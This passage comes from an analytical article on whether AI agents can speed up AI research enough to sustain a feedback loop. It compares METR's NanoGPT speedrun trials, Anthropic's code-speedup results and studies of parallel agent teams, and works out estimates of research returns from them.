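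At the highest estimate, the 9 percent would already be above the threshold. The average over 16 points may also hide a recent rise. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, each would have been worth 17 percent.

Other corrections have the opposite effect. Labor is only part of the research input, and if it makes up half, a fourfold gain in what people produce gives 4 percent a point, not 9. Research input may also be growing faster than threefold now that companies run so many agents, which would lower r and raise the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues' conclusion that the loop cannot yet sustain itself is reasonable as a best guess but could easily be wrong.

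Companies could provide better data, but their own evidence is sometimes thin. Early in 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily replace its entry-level researchers. METR reviewed that judgment and noted that it relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members, because most of the company's tests had become too easy to show the model's limits.

### What agents add to well-optimized code

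METR compared what agents and people could each achieve for the same money. It used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard in the shortest time. From May 2024 to March 2026, 36 contributors cut the record from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes in 77 steps, according to METR (2026). After interviewing two of the most active contributors, METR estimated that each further 1 percent improvement takes about 16 hours of human work, or $2,500.

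METR then ran agents in six long trials, starting from a record set in March 2026. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be random variation in training times, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements. The best agents matched people only up to a budget of about $3,000, which buys a gain of roughly 1.2 percent from human work. On larger budgets, people achieved more for the money. The Decoder compares these sums with an estimated $250,000 of human effort on the contest and notes that METR did not test the newest models.

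Experiments accounted for 70 to 90 percent of the cost of most trials. METR says its setup was probably wasteful, but the agents' progress had flattened by the end, so it doubts that cheaper experiments would have produced a much faster program.

Anthropic reports far larger gains on a similar task. It gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. The average speedup rose from about 3-fold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a 4-fold speedup. The results differ partly because people had spent almost two years improving NanoGPT before METR's agents began. Anthropic warns that the speedup depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves.

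METR explains the flattening by comparing research to picking apples. An agent can reach only some kinds of improvement, so it finds those easily and then stalls, while people can keep finding more. A surge of such agents would raise output quickly once and then add very little. An estimate of λ would therefore be high if based on the first few weeks and close to zero if based on the following year.

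People have not stalled in this way on NanoGPT. METR found that the human effort behind each record and the average improvement per record have both stayed roughly constant since January 2025. Taken literally, this would mean a β near zero for human work. The result surprised METR, and it rests partly on an AI system's estimates of how long each contribution took, which METR calls very speculative.

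### Adding agents to one problem

None of these studies varied the number of agents, as Trammell's proposed test would. If increasingly large groups of agents worked on a problem such as NanoGPT for the same length of time, researchers could see when extra agents mostly repeat each other's work, and whether better coordination tools raise that limit. It would be difficult to tell whether extra agents added less because they were working in parallel or because later improvements are normally harder.

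Anthropic had a group of Claude agents work in parallel on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. Two human researchers achieved 23 percent of the possible improvement in about a week. The agents achieved 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. The method did not work as well on full-size models. The experiment also can't show how much the extra agents contributed, because it had no single agent for comparison.

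*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the closest published test to Trammell's proposal. The researchers gave agents 12 hours on each of 12 problems, which ranged from proving mathematical results to writing faster programs for graphics chips. A program scored every attempt, so the researchers could keep the best one. They compared agents working alone, teams of ten that shared notes in a forum, and, on four problems, single teams of up to 100. Their main model was Qwen3.8-27B, which is much smaller than the leading companies' best models.

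| Problem | One agent, average | Team of ten, average | Best of ten teams compared with best of 100 lone agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer-checked mathematical proof (0 to 100) | 3.5 | 23.2 | +188% |
| Classifying points in a network (0 to 100) | 52.1 | 79.0 | +17% |
| Speeding up an image-recognition program (times faster) | 3.58 | 6.74 | +33% |
| Finding a way to attack a browser (0 to 16) | 3.75 | 5.40 | +17% |
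| Choosing which data to label (0 to 1) | 0.451 | 0.530 | −2% |

*Selected from the 12 problems of Wang and colleagues.*

Teams of ten agents scored 27 percent higher than lone agents on average across all 12 problems, when each approach used 100 agents in total. Teams helped most on the problems that single agents rarely solved. Adding more lone agents helped less and less. On each problem, 20 of them achieved 60 to 94 percent of the gain that about 100 did.

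Wang and colleagues explain this with a simple model. If N agents work independently and their scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of σ, the best score will be about

average score + σ × √(2 ln N)

Going from 100 agents to 10,000 therefore raises the best agent's lead over the average by only 41 percent. The model correctly predicted whether teams or lone agents would do better on 9 of the 12 problems, but it was far off where the scores didn't follow a normal distribution.

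Extra copies helped GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's leading models, even less, because it scored well but got similar results each time. For the same money, teams of the small model beat it on four of eight problems. Identical AI copies can therefore add little when they compete, just as they do when a company averages their judgments.

Large teams hit a ceiling of the kind Trammell describes. When a single team grew from 64 to 100 agents, scores fell on all four problems, so λ was negative over that range. Brooks found the same effect in late software projects. Ten separate teams of ten beat one team of 100 by 8 to 30 percent, so the researchers could raise the ceiling by reorganizing the agents, without new technology.

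Scores are hard to convert into λ. The image-recognition program is the easiest case because its score is a speedup. Relative to the original program, a single agent achieved 1.84 doublings of speed and a team of ten achieved 2.75, or 1.5 times as many. The implied λ is 0.18 if we ignore the rising difficulty of each doubling, and about 0.20 with an r of 1.2. Both figures are close to the average in the growth literature, but they come from one program and one small model.

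The network problem gives a very different answer. A single agent's average score rose only from 52.0 after 6 hours to 52.7 after 12. At that pace, it would have needed about ten days to match what a team of ten did in 12 hours, which would mean a λ of 1.3. Lone agents get stuck, so the formula counts the benefit of a fresh approach as a benefit of extra effort. The score also has a maximum of 100, so agents have less to gain as they approach it. Measuring how long groups of different sizes take to reach the same score would avoid some of these problems.

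Smaller experiments also suggest that adding agents is not enough, but their results differ on how to organize them. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), four agents working in parallel beat one on three of four problems, by 21 percent in one case. They did no better than one on the problem closest to AI research, improving a small chatbot called nanochat. The experiments in *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) used up to a billion tokens (the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes). When nobody assigned tasks, agents repeatedly built the same feature, and progress was slower in every comparison.

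Wang and colleagues, by contrast, found that their teams did worse when one agent acted as manager and assigned tasks. In *AReaL-RSI* (2026), agents that shared results and had specialized roles produced programs with 1.9 to 27.5 percent less delay than agents exploring independently, and 1.3 to 33.9 percent less than agents that only shared results. The larger maximum in the second comparison means that sharing without roles was worse than working alone in at least one case. These studies used different models and problems, so it is too early to say which kind of organization works best, but the differences in performance are large enough to affect any estimate of λ.

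*ENPIRE* (2026) describes an experiment in which each AI agent tested ways of training its own robot and could copy successful methods from other agents. Adding more pairs of agents and robots drastically cut the time needed to find a method that usually worked. But the amount of equipment grew with the number of agents, so the experiment resembles a crash program more than an AI company with fixed compute.
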